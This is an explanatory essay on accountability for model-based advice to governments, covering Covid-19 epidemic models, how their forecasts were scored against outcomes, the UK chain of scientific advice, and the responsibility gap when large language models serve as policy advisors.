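# Accountability for Model-Based Advice to Governments, from Pandemic Forecasts to AI Advisors

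## Models, forecasts and the chain of advice

Model-based advice to a government relies on a model, meaning a set of equations or a computer program that represents some part of the world. Finance ministries have long used models of the economy. In the Covid-19 pandemic, governments consulted models of infection when deciding whether to close schools, order people to stay at home and, later, lift those orders. Few ministers could check such a model themselves. Officials now also consult general-purpose AI systems, which raise the same difficulty in a new form. The pandemic is the best-documented precedent, because statisticians can score its forecasts and public inquiries have examined who told ministers what.

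### How an epidemic model works

An epidemic model starts from assumptions about how often people meet, how easily the infection passes between them and how ill it makes them. The UK government's plain-language guide *Introduction to epidemiological modelling, October 2021* (2021) lists three inputs: details of the population, such as its age distribution; estimates of how the virus, the disease and people behave; and a description of how the population and the virus interact. The numerical inputs are the model's parameters.

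A standard epidemic model sorts people into compartments. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers US health departments a version with four: susceptible, latent (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered. The share of the population newly infected each day is the susceptible share times the infectious share times a transmission rate, β, which combines contact and infectiousness. People leave the infectious group at a recovery rate, γ. Dividing β by γ gives the basic reproduction number, R0, which is how many people one case infects when nobody is immune. If β is 0.5 a day and people stay infectious for five days (γ = 0.2), R0 is 2.5. Cutting contacts by 40% lowers the reproduction number to 1.5. Immunity also lowers it, because each infectious person meets fewer people who can catch the disease.

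The next step adds severity. Brouwer and colleagues turn infections into reported cases, and cases into hospital admissions and deaths, using a ratio and a delay for each. Early in an outbreak the arithmetic is simple. If a health department receives 100 case reports today and reports double every d days, it can expect 100 × 2^(t/d) reports on day t. If the doubling time is five days and one case in twenty goes to hospital ten days after the report, there will be 1,600 new cases on day 20 but only 20 admissions, because those patients come from the 400 cases reported on day 10. The 1,600 cases will lead to 80 admissions on day 30, even if transmission stops on day 20.

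Errors in the assumptions compound with each generation of infection, the step from one person's infection to the infections that person causes. Each generation multiplies cases by the reproduction number, so over eight generations a reproduction number of 1.3 multiplies cases by about 8, and 1.5 multiplies them by about 26. In the example above, a 48% cut in contacts gives 1.3 and a 40% cut gives 1.5. Surveys of behaviour may well fail to distinguish these cuts, yet the smaller one leads to about three times as many new patients. When the reproduction number is near 1, it is uncertain even whether cases will rise or fall. After eight generations, 0.9 turns 100 cases into 43, while 1.1 turns them into 214.

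The resulting ranges can be very wide. Starting from one infected person in Michigan and plausible ranges for each parameter, Brouwer and colleagues projected 54,000 new infections a day after six weeks, with a 95% range from 12,000 to 653,000. More case reports do not always help, because a large population at risk with few of its infections reported can produce the same curve of cases as a smaller population with more of them reported, and a modeller cannot tell from the curve alone which is true. Turning points are even harder to predict. Castro and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, argued that nobody can calculate with certainty when growth will stop until it has stopped.

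### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and counterfactuals

At a workshop recorded in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin, a modeller at Imperial College London, warned against the common habit of calling all the outputs of such models "forecasts", because they are different kinds of claims.

A forecast gives probabilities for what will happen, and anyone can score it once the outcome is known. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, call it an unconditional prediction, meaning that a single set of probabilities has to account for everything uncertain, including what the government and the public will do next. According to *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada*, the country's public health agency forecast the course of Covid-19 and presented the forecast alongside short what-if runs in which restrictions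 tightened or relaxed.

A projection shows what would happen if current trends continued and policy and behaviour did not change. In autumn 2020 the UK's official modelling group projected that daily hospital admissions in England could match or exceed those of the spring. A government may act on such a projection to prevent the projected outcome, so a later fall in admissions does not count against the projection.

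A scenario shows what would follow if a stated set of assumptions held, and scenarios usually come in sets. Runge and colleagues reviewed 17 rounds from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, in which several teams ran the same assumptions through different models. Six rounds combined each option in a decision, such as whether to extend vaccination to children, with each of two possibilities for something outside anyone's control, typically the properties of a new variant or how fast immunity wanes. Readers can then see whether the same option is better under both possibilities. A "reasonable worst case" is also a scenario, with assumptions that modellers choose to be pessimistic but plausible.

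A counterfactual is an estimate of what would have happened if a different decision had been made. Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reported one from the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, which estimated that the UK governments' failure to act more promptly could have led to more than 20,000 deaths. Death counts can't directly confirm that number because the alternative never happened, so the estimate depends on a model, as the advice to the governments did.

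Official documents do not always follow these definitions. *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an independent report on the UK's pandemic (January 2023 version), tells future advisers that "Modelling is not forecasting", yet lists short-term forecasts among the modelling group's standard products. The label matters because it determines whether events can show the modeller to be wrong. According to the UK government's guide, comparing a scenario with what happened teaches less about the modelling than about the effects of the decision. That is fair when the scenario's assumptions turned out to be wrong, but a large error does count against the model when they came true or nearly so.

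Runge and colleagues point out that a set of scenarios becomes a forecast once it covers the main uncertainties and someone gives each scenario a probability. If the modellers decline to give probabilities, the minister who reads the scenarios has to supply them, knowingly or not.

### Intervals, calibration and ensembles

A prediction interval is a range that, according to the forecaster, will contain the outcome with a stated probability. Brouwer and colleagues retrospectively used Michigan's data for October 2020 to project 6,600 reported cases a day two weeks after 1 November, with a 50% interval of 5,400 to 8,300 and a 95% interval of 4,100 to 12,000. They set the width partly by hand, letting each fitted parameter vary by 25% either way, and they acknowledge that noisier data may need more variation. The intervals also depend on current trends continuing. For both reasons, the stated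 95% probability needs testing.

The test of a forecaster's prediction intervals is their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Of 100 outcomes, about 95 should fall inside their 95% intervals, and if only 60 do, the forecaster is overconfident. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. A single outcome is not enough to judge either coverage or calibration. A forecaster can also achieve good coverage with uselessly wide intervals, so statisticians prefer scoring rules that penalise width as well as misses.

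An ensemble is a single forecast made by combining several models. Modellers combine projections and estimates of the present in the same way. From about May 2020, the UK group estimated the current reproduction number by combining at least three models, and often more than ten, with equal weight. *Chapter 5* credits the practice with lowering the risk from coding errors and from the biases of any one model. Combining models cannot remove an error that they all share. If every team assumes the same wrong figure for a vaccine's effectiveness, their agreement is not evidence that the figure is right.

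### From modeller to public

In the UK, university teams took their modelling results to SPI-M-O, the modelling sub-group of SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser and the Chief Medical Officer for England chaired SAGE and took its advice to ministers. Ministers made the decisions, and they and the press told the public. Denmark, the Netherlands and Australia instead brought modellers into government.

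The chain of advice can first lose information before any model runs, when the question is chosen. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the Inquiry's report on political decision-making, quotes the modeller John Edmunds on early March 2020. He said SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was not clear to him that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers could hardly weigh an option for which they had no numbers.

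The committee combines several teams' results into one agreed position. This catches mistakes, but it also "reduces the profile of the quantitative results" in favour of qualitative insights, according to *Chapter 5*. A team's assumptions or the size of a disagreement can be lost in the process. SAGE's official output was its minutes, which the two chairs signed off. Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer, told the Inquiry that SAGE gave a central view and indicated the spread of opinion around it "where necessary". A minister reading the minutes would not see the spread of opinion where someone had judged it unnecessary to include.

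When a chief adviser relays scientific advice, ministers lose the chance to question the people who did the work. Nicola Sturgeon, then First Minister of Scotland, set up a separate advisory group partly because her ministers could not question SAGE's participants. In Wales, the public health agency's advice reached ministers through the chief medical officer. Mark Drakeford, the First Minister, could not rule out that hearing the agency's view more directly would have changed what his government did. Epidemic models also don't cover jobs or schooling, so unless someone else provides that evidence, the minister sees figures for the epidemic but nothing on the other effects of a decision.

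The public sees the least detail of the modelling advice. When four modelling groups drew up scenarios for the winter of 2020, many news outlets concentrated on the most pessimistic of the four. Ministers simplified the advice in a different way. On the day Hallett's report came out, Nick Triggle of BBC News recalled how often decision-makers had repeated the mantra of "following the science", a phrase that omits the politicians' own choice at the end of the chain.

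### Who answers, and for what

Accountability can loosely mean something close to good conduct, but it also has a narrower sense that an observer can check for. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined the narrower sense in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and need not follow in every case, but Bovens argues that they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

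Transparency alone is therefore not enough, since publishing a document does not oblige anyone to examine it or its author to reply. In its response to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2026) pointed to guidance under which SAGE's papers and minutes will be published "as and when appropriate" in future emergencies. A forum could use this material, but publishing it would not create a forum.

The definition separates accountability for the model, the advice and the decision, which public argument tends to run together. The modellers are chiefly the ones who answer for the model, to their peers and to the committee. They must account for whether the code works and whether the intervals reflect the real uncertainty. They share some of this responsibility with policy officials, who in the UK supplied some assumptions, such as the speed of the vaccine rollout, and left others to the modellers. The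 committee's chairs and the chief advisers answer for what they passed on and what they left out, to ministers at the time and to an inquiry later. Ministers answer for the decision to parliament, the courts and the voters. They may reject sound advice for good reasons that no epidemic model includes. But if they accept poor advice without asking an obvious question, the modellers' error does not excuse that failure.

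### AI advisors

An AI advisor is an AI system whose forecasts, analysis or recommendations inform a policy decision that people make. It is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast quantities of text to continue the text it is given. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six such models on Romanian legislative proposals. It describes a new category of potential advisory tool that can analyse legislation, draft policy arguments and generate strategic recommendations on demand.

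*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains to policymakers how a large language model produces an answer. The model splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of this draw, the same question can produce different answers. The answer reads as confident and fluent whether or not it is correct, and the paper advises officials to treat it as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources.

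An epidemic model covers one subject, returns numbers and has a list of parameters. There may be hundreds, but a critic can find the one for infectiousness, change only that and run the model again. An AI advisor takes questions on any subject, answers in prose and has no such list. An official can ask it to state its assumptions, but the reply is also generated text and is not guaranteed to match whatever produced the first answer. Prose also tends to use words like "likely" instead of probabilities, which makes it hard to score. An AI system can write and run an epidemic model, and a critic can inspect that code like any other, but the choice of model and the interpretation of its results would still reach the official as prose.

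Language models also differ from pandemic models in their place in the chain of advice. Fourie and colleagues divide policymaking into collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting, and they see uses for language models in all four stages. One system can thus do work that in the pandemic passed from modellers to a committee to a chief adviser. That removes some of the points at which meaning was lost, but it also removes the people at those points who might have objected.

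Nor can an AI advisor be the actor in Bovens's relationship. It can generate a justification on request, but it holds no office it could lose, and no forum can sanction it. Fourie and colleagues conclude that a named person must answer for each decision to which a language model contributed. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) finds that international policy documents almost uniformly state that responsibility must stay with humans, but that there is no clear and uniform legal route for assigning it when AI-generated advice harms a user. The evidence for that gap comes from therapy chatbots, where the person harmed is the one who asked for the advice, whereas advice to a ministry can harm people who never saw the question or the answer.

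## Short-term forecasts scored against outcomes

From April 2020, research teams in the United States filed weekly Covid-19 forecasts with a public archive, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, before the outcomes were known. A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran the archive with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. A European hub followed in March 2021. The teams used a common format, so statisticians could score all the forecasts by the same rule.

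### How to score an interval

The rule has to favour narrow intervals while making false precision expensive. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the one the hubs adopted, which builds on the interval score. Suppose an interval runs from l to u and should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.2 for an 80% interval. Its score is

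IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the interval)

The distance is l − y if the outcome falls below the interval, y − u if it falls above, and zero if it falls inside. Lower scores are better.

Suppose two teams each give an 80% interval for next week's hospital admissions, and 260 patients arrive. Each team's score starts at the width of its interval, and lower scores are better. With α at 0.2, each admission by which the interval misses the outcome adds 10 points. The first team forecast 100 to 200, so its interval is 100 wide and misses by 60, for a score of 100 + 600 = 700. The second team forecast 50 to 300 and scores only its width, 250. If 150 patients had arrived, the first team would have had the better score, 100 against 250. The first team scores better for any outcome between 85 and 215. Outside that range, its penalty is more than the 150 points it saves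 with a narrower interval.

The multiplier 2/α also removes the incentive to report an interval the forecaster doesn't believe in. Raising the upper end of an 80% interval by one admission adds one point to the score for the extra width, but cuts the penalty by ten points if the outcome lies above the interval. A forecaster who puts the chance of that at exactly 10% expects the two effects to cancel, so moving the end in either direction would not improve the expected score. The same is true of the lower end. The interval the forecaster believes in therefore has the lowest expected score, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

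For deaths, the US hub asked for a median and 11 intervals, with stated probabilities from 10% to 98%. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines them. With median m and K intervals, it is

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

If both teams in the example gave a median of 150 and only the 80% interval, the first would score (55 + 70)/1.5, or about 83, and the second (55 + 25)/1.5, or about 53. The WIS is in the same units as the data, here admissions. For a forecaster who gives a single number, it equals the size of the error. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the WIS the de facto standard in the field.

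Weighted interval scores (WIS) rise with the size of the epidemic, so evaluators divide them by the score of a naive baseline. The hubs' baseline repeats the latest weekly count and sets the width of its intervals from past week-to-week changes. A model with a relative WIS of 1 did no better than the baseline, while a value of 0.6 means 40% less error. Evaluators compare models in pairs, using only the targets both models forecast, so that a team gains little by skipping difficult weeks.

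### Deaths in the United States

The main evaluation of the US death forecasts is Cramer and colleagues (2022), *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. It covers 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021, and mostly concerns forecasts one to four weeks ahead. Of the 27 models it compared with a baseline that repeats last week's figure, 18 did better, including the hub's own ensemble, which had the lowest error, with a relative WIS of 0.61. Two individual models came close, at 0.63 and 0.64. But an official who picked one of the 26 individual models at random would have had about a one-in-three chance of doing no better than the baseline.

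Most of the models were also overconfident, although the ensemble was close to well calibrated. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes and its 50% intervals contained 53%. Three models' 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes, and the worst contained 31%. Even models with low error could be overconfident. One from the University of Southern California had 25% less error than the baseline, but its 95% intervals contained only 52% of outcomes. Its central estimates were useful, but anyone who used its upper limits to plan for the worst case would often have seen outcomes exceed them.

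Error grew as teams forecast further ahead. It was about 76% higher at four weeks than at one week. Only two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their scores were 2.9 to 4 times worse at 20 weeks than at one. The largest part of the difference came from outcomes above the forecast, which suggests that the teams gave too little probability to another wave.

Cramer and colleagues separately examined periods of rapid change, which the averages obscure, and found that models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan, they contained it at least 95% of the time, but only because they were very wide.

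### Cases, and the decision to stop

Forecasts of cases would be more useful than forecasts of deaths, because people test positive well before they die, so a government that expects a surge in cases still has time to act. But the case forecasts were much less reliable. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) scored 9.7 million case forecasts submitted between July 2020 and December 2021. At state level, only seven of 22 teams' models beat the baseline. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographical scale, and one team's 95% intervals contained as few as 23%.

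The forecasts failed most often when they mattered most. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the states' outcomes even one week ahead. Forecasts that cases would rise were most common at the peak, when the rise was about to end. The baseline, which always predicts no change, beat most teams during rises and falls. According to Lopez and colleagues, it did so only because its intervals were wider. The teams had more information about the epidemic but were overconfident in their forecasts.

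The hub's directors responded to this record by shortening their official forecasts. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues explained in a public post that they had cut the horizon of the case forecast from four weeks to two on 6 September 2021, and to one week on 27 September. They also limited hospital forecasts to 14 days. At one week, the ensemble's 95% intervals had contained about 90% of outcomes for cases, hospital admissions and deaths alike. The share for cases was below 80% at three and four weeks, while for deaths it was still 88% at four weeks. The hub kept producing the longer forecasts for research but left them out of its routine publications.

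Reich and colleagues acknowledged that they had set no criterion in advance. After seeing the results, they chose an informal rule that a forecast fit for publication should never go more than three weeks in a row with fewer than half of the outcomes inside its 95% intervals. The rule is sensible, but it came ten months after the failure of November 2020. An agency that set such a rule before its first forecast would know during a wave when to stop publishing. Forecasts later failed even at the shorter horizon. The CDC, which applied its own criteria, stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

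### Europe, and a harder benchmark

The pattern in Europe was similar. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, by Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, evaluated a year of forecasts for 32 countries, from March 2021 to March 2022. It scored each model for each country, horizon and outcome, relative to a baseline that repeated the last figure. The ensemble beat 91% of the other models' scores for deaths and 83% of those for cases. The typical individual score was 1.04, slightly worse than the baseline. For deaths, the ensemble's median relative WIS rose only from 0.69 at one week to 0.76 at four. For cases it rose from 0.62 to 0.9, so most of its advantage over the baseline had gone by the fourth week.

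Sherratt and colleagues give three reasons why deaths were easier to forecast than cases. One infection typically leads to the next in less than a week, so a case forecast more than two weeks ahead spans several generations of infection and holds only if both transmission and testing stay the same throughout. Deaths follow infections after long and varied delays, which smooths out sudden spikes. Health authorities also reported deaths more consistently than cases. A fourth reason is that forecasters of deaths could look at recent case counts, whereas forecasters of cases had no equally good early signal.

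Whether a model beats the baseline depends on which baseline is used. *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts* (Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues, 2023) used a more demanding one, a quadratic curve fitted to the last five weekly totals of US deaths and extended forward, which can follow an accelerating epidemic. The paper compared this curve with eight teams that had submitted forecasts without a gap from June 2020 to March 2021. One week ahead, no team beat the curve, and the curve often beat the teams by more than chance would explain. The teams' one-week forecasts of the cumulative total were on average between about 2,500 and 5,100 deaths too low, while the curve's average error was about 100.

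At three and four weeks the order partly reversed. Between June and October 2020, some teams and the ensemble were significantly more accurate than the curve. The ensemble stayed ahead from November to March, but that lead could have been due to chance. Each half of the test had only 20 weekly observations, too few to detect small differences. The result still fits the findings of Cramer and colleagues, in which 11 models beat the flat baseline at one week and 19 beat it at four. A government hardly needs an epidemic model to forecast next week's deaths. The models became useful a few weeks ahead, although their forecasts were less accurate in absolute terms at that range.

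### Why combining helped, and why it missed the turns

The ensemble succeeds partly because averaging lets errors in opposite directions cancel. If three teams forecast 80, 110 and 170 and the outcome is 120, they are wrong by 40, 10 and 50, an average of 33, while their mean forecast of 120 is exactly right. Errors rarely cancel this neatly, but the error of the mean forecast can never exceed the average of the individual errors. The same holds for the WIS when the modellers average the ends of the intervals. One absurd forecast can still make both the ensemble's error and the average error large, so the European hub switched from a mean to a median in July 2021. When Sherratt and colleagues recalculated both ensembles for one-week death forecasts, the simple mean had 81% more error than the baseline and the median 39% less.

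The US ensemble also beat nearly every individual model over the long run, which the arithmetic does not explain. It did so because no individual model remained the most accurate. The ensemble produced the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one in the top half more than 75% of the time. An official who switched to whichever team had done best last month would often have switched too late. Reich and colleagues spent much of their research on giving more weight to teams with good records, but the gains were too small to justify changing the official forecast.

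How forecasts are combined also affects how much of their disagreement the reader can see. Suppose one model's 80% interval is 100 to 200 and another's is 400 to 500. Averaging the ends of the intervals gives 250 to 350, a range that neither team considers likely. Pooling the two models' probabilities instead gives an interval of roughly 120 to 480, if both distributions are bell-shaped, and the reader can see that the teams disagree. The US hub took medians of the interval ends, while the UK group pooled probabilities.

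Combining forecasts does not correct an error that the models share. Only three of the 26 case models that Lopez and colleagues examined assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. The others largely carried existing conditions forward, and a combination of such forecasts does the same. If seven of 20 teams correctly forecast a sharp rise, the median still falls among the other 13 forecasts. Reich and colleagues report that one model that included data on new variants predicted several upswings in cases fairly well but often overshot badly near the peak. Extra data from digital sources improved case forecasts mainly when cases were stable and often did not help when they were rising fast.

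Judging forecasters only on turning points would be unfair, however, because someone who predicts a sharp turn every week will score well in the weeks when one comes. A fairer criticism is that most teams did not make their prediction intervals wide enough. A team that cannot foresee a turn can still widen its intervals to allow for one.

### England's combined projections

In August 2020, SPI-M-O, the UK government's modelling group, replaced its short-term forecasts with weekly projections of hospital admissions, occupied beds and deaths over the next four to six weeks. A group at the UK Health Security Agency took over producing them in early 2021. In *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*, Manley, Bayley and colleagues (2024) scored the projections published between November 2021 and December 2022. The projections assumed that nothing would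 change except immunity, so scoring them as forecasts would usually be unfair. But England had almost no legal Covid restrictions in those months, and the modellers accept that the difference between projections and forecasts was then minimal.

The combined projection was more dependable than any single model in it. Its relative scores for hospital admissions varied less, only one model had a better median score, and its coverage was the best overall. The models with the narrowest intervals had the lowest coverage, so precision was again a poor guide to reliability. All the models tended to project too many admissions, especially around peaks. The cause may well be the same as for the American error, though the two look like opposites, since a trend carried forward is too low while growth is speeding up and too high once growth stops.

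The scoring scale partly determines which weeks look worst. The ordinary WIS gives an error of 100 admissions the same penalty whether the true figure was 200 or 2,000, so large outbreaks dominate the average. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, question whether forecasts should be scored on raw counts. When Manley and colleagues used logarithms, which make the errors approximately proportional, the projections did badly at the troughs of the epidemic as well as at its peaks.

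The scored period starts after the last national lockdown, so it excludes the most disputed decisions, and the scores don't show how good the projections were in the autumn of 2020. The English results are also harder for outsiders to check, because the American hub put its forecasts in a public repository, while the English data and code are sensitive and only partly available. The modellers whose work was being scored helped to write both evaluations, which makes independent access more important.

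### Influenza, and models built with AI

The CDC has run a similar exercise for influenza since 2013. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts of hospital admissions over three winters, at horizons up to three weeks. The table gives results for the ensemble the CDC used, an unweighted median. Errors are relative to a baseline of 1, and coverage is for 95% intervals.

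| Season | Error, national | Error, states | Coverage, national | Coverage, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 81% | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 91% | 92% |
| 2024–25 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 92% | 91% |

The ensemble beat the baseline every winter, by the widest margin in 2024–25, a season with several peaks. Its forecasts were also overconfident every winter, most clearly in 2022–23, when the flu came unusually early. Flu forecasters had years of data on a familiar disease, which Covid forecasters lacked in 2020.

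Frutos and colleagues also tested whether weights based on recent performance would have helped. In each winter some weighting scheme beat the plain median, but no scheme did so in all three winters both nationally and for the states. A mean weighted by the previous two weeks' scores had 20% less error than the plain median nationally in 2024–25, but 2.3 times as much in 2022–23. Nobody could have known beforehand which scheme would work best in a given winter, and the researchers conclude that the plain median may remain the better choice for now.

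Machine-learning models, which learn patterns from data and need not represent how infection spreads, have been included in the hubs since 2020. Unlike the language models that now enter general forecasting contests, they produce the same intervals as the other hub models, so the same scores apply. In the US death forecasts, Georgia Tech's deep-learning model did well, with 25% less error than the baseline, but the ensemble had 39% less. For cases, a combination of three machine-learning models called LNQ-ens1 did better than the ensemble on most measures, and its 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographical scale. However, its team set the weights by hand each week and stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, which the other models forecast poorly. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the algorithms, the data or the human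 judgement explained its performance.

A newer example is Influpaint, a generative diffusion model. Diffusion models, which are behind many AI image generators, learn to turn random noise into realistic examples of their training data. Influpaint treats a flu season like a picture with a missing part and fills in the weeks that have not happened yet. Its developers entered it in the CDC's influenza challenge for three seasons. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports that it came ninth of 17 in 2022–23 and that its 50% intervals contained only 36% of outcomes. An earlier version of the paper reports that it placed near the bottom in 2023–24. In 2024–25 it was among the top models, and 38 models had enough forecasts to be evaluated that season, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*.

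The later rankings leave out the CDC's ensembles, so a high rank does not show that Influpaint beat the official forecast. Because the developers changed the algorithm and its training data between seasons, each winter's score is for a somewhat different system, and the good score covers only one season. An agency that adopts an AI model because of its record needs to ask which version produced that record and how much of it would still apply after the next update.

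### From a good score to a better decision

Scores can show which forecasts were closer to the truth, whether their stated ranges were reliable, and at what horizon a forecast was no longer more accurate than a simple rule. Every score depends on a judgement about which errors matter. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of how many hospital beds patients will need. One has an average of 60 and a wide spread, and the other has an average of 80 and a narrower spread. The actual need turns out to be 190. The logarithmic score, a common alternative to the WIS, uses only the probability that each forecast gave to exactly 190, and it rates the first forecast higher. The WIS accounts for how far each forecast was from 190 and rates the second higher. Someone preparing for the pessimistic end of each forecast would have had 118 beds under the first and 128 under the second, so the second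 was more useful, although both fell far short.

Even the right score may be irrelevant to a particular decision. In the week with 260 admissions, the interval of 50 to 300 scored far better than 100 to 200. A hospital with room for 320 patients would have done nothing on either forecast, so the difference in score did not matter to its manager. It mattered a great deal to the manager of a hospital with room for 220, who would have opened more beds on the forecast of 50 to 300 but seen no danger in the forecast of 100 to 200. In *When are predictions useful?*, Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024) propose a version of the WIS that requires the evaluator to say what the forecast is for and set a threshold for usefulness to match.

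Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of a forecast's usefulness. Deaths were the easiest outcome to forecast partly because they come last, when it is too late to prevent the infections that cause them. If a forecast of a surge persuades people to stay at home, the surge may not happen, and the forecast will score badly because people heeded it. Cramer and colleagues list this feedback among the difficulties of forecasting an epidemic. It is less of a problem one week ahead than at longer horizons, where people have more time to respond. The US Scenario Modeling Hub, which works at longer horizons, states its assumptions about policy and behaviour partly for that reason.

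To show that a forecast improved a decision, an evaluator would need to know whether the official used it and what the official would have done without it, and then estimate what difference the change in the decision made. The hubs' archives record forecasts and outcomes, but not what anyone decided after reading the forecasts.

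## Scenarios and what-if estimates checked after the event

The forecasts in the hubs' archives had dates and probabilities, so statisticians could score them. Some of the pandemic's best-known figures had neither. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated half a million deaths in Britain under a scenario in which the epidemic was uncontrolled. The estimate that an earlier lockdown in England might have prevented 23,000 deaths was a counterfactual. Modellers and their critics disagree about whether anyone can hold modellers accountable for such figures.

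Modellers argue that a warning is meant to prompt action. If the government closes the pubs because a scenario showed hospitals overflowing, and beds then stay empty, counting that as an error would penalise the modellers for a warning that worked. *Chapter 5*, written by official advisers, adds that scenarios cannot be predictions, because they depend on assumptions about future policy and behaviour, and each heavily influences the other. The advisers complain of substantial pressure throughout the pandemic to "predict" what would happen next.

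Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, reply that nobody ever validated the models for predicting the effects of interventions. They call the predictions of unvalidated models "mathematicalized opinions". The complaint has force because a minister who acts on a scenario has to believe that the harm would otherwise follow. Modellers can say they were right if the harm comes and that their warning worked if it doesn't, so nobody can hold them to the claim.

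The modellers' argument, however, excuses only some errors. An error still counts against the model if the scenario's assumptions held, so anyone reviewing a scenario afterwards needs to check the assumptions before judging the model. A warning can upset only assumptions about things people can change, mainly policy and behaviour. It has no effect on how deadly a virus is, so the government's response to a warning does not excuse an error in that estimate.

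### Report 9 and its death tolls

On 16 March 2020, a week before the UK's lockdown, *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) set out scenarios for Great Britain and the United States. The team had adapted its program, CovidSim, from a model of pandemic influenza. CovidSim simulates individual people who live in households, go to school or work and meet others in the wider community. In the simulations, about a third of infections happened at home, a third in schools and workplaces and a third elsewhere.

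Imperial College London's Report 9 on COVID-19 assumed a basic reproduction number of 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tested values from 2.0 to 2.6. It used Chinese data to estimate that 0.9% of infected people would die, with a 95% range of 0.4% to 1.4%. Some other inputs had weaker evidence. The estimate that 30% of hospital patients would need critical care came from early reports passed on by a clinician, and the assumption that half of those patients would die came from expert opinion.

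With no control measures, the model projected that 81% of people in Great Britain would be infected and 510,000 would die. A reader can roughly check the death toll by hand. 81% of about 65 million people is 53 million infections, and a fatality rate of 0.9% gives about 470,000 deaths. The low and high ends of the range for the fatality rate give 210,000 and 740,000. Ferguson and colleagues published that range but gave no range for the death toll. They did check that their comparison between policies held for fatality rates from 0.25% to 1%, which mattered more for the decision.

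They also called the do-nothing case unlikely, and thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour without a government order. No country tried doing nothing, so no outcome can refute the figure of 510,000, but it can still mislead as a benchmark. *The coronavirus response*, a critique of pandemic modelling, notes how dramatic the results look when a run without measures is set beside runs with them. If people in the first run carry on as usual while hospitals overflow, the comparison counts all the caution they would have shown anyway as an effect of government measures.

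Ferguson and colleagues compared two strategies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic without stopping it. The best version combined isolation of cases, quarantine for their households and distancing for the over-70s. It would halve deaths to about 250,000 and cut peak demand for critical care by two-thirds, but the peak would still be eight times what hospitals could supply. Suppression would push the reproduction number below 1 through distancing for everyone and perhaps closing schools and universities. The table gives deaths in Great Britain over two years. The ranges reflect different thresholds for triggering distancing and closures, from 60 to 400 new critical-care cases a week.

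| Basic reproduction number | No measures | Isolation, quarantine and distancing for all | The same, plus school and university closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 44,000–47,000 | 5,600–26,000 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 61,000–68,000 | 6,900–31,000 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 85,000–98,000 | 8,700–39,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000–120,000 | 12,000–48,000 |

Ferguson et al. (2020) concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". They had reached that view only in the previous few days, after experience in Italy and the UK doubled the planners' estimate of demand for critical care. Their model could not support that conclusion on its own, because they had set aside the economic and ethical implications of both suppression and mitigation. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, told the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry that scientists should advise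 on the effects of different policies without campaigning for specific ones. Calling one option the only viable one comes close to campaigning for it. He also told the Inquiry that he had no meetings or discussions with ministers during the pandemic, so any caveats ministers heard came from someone else.

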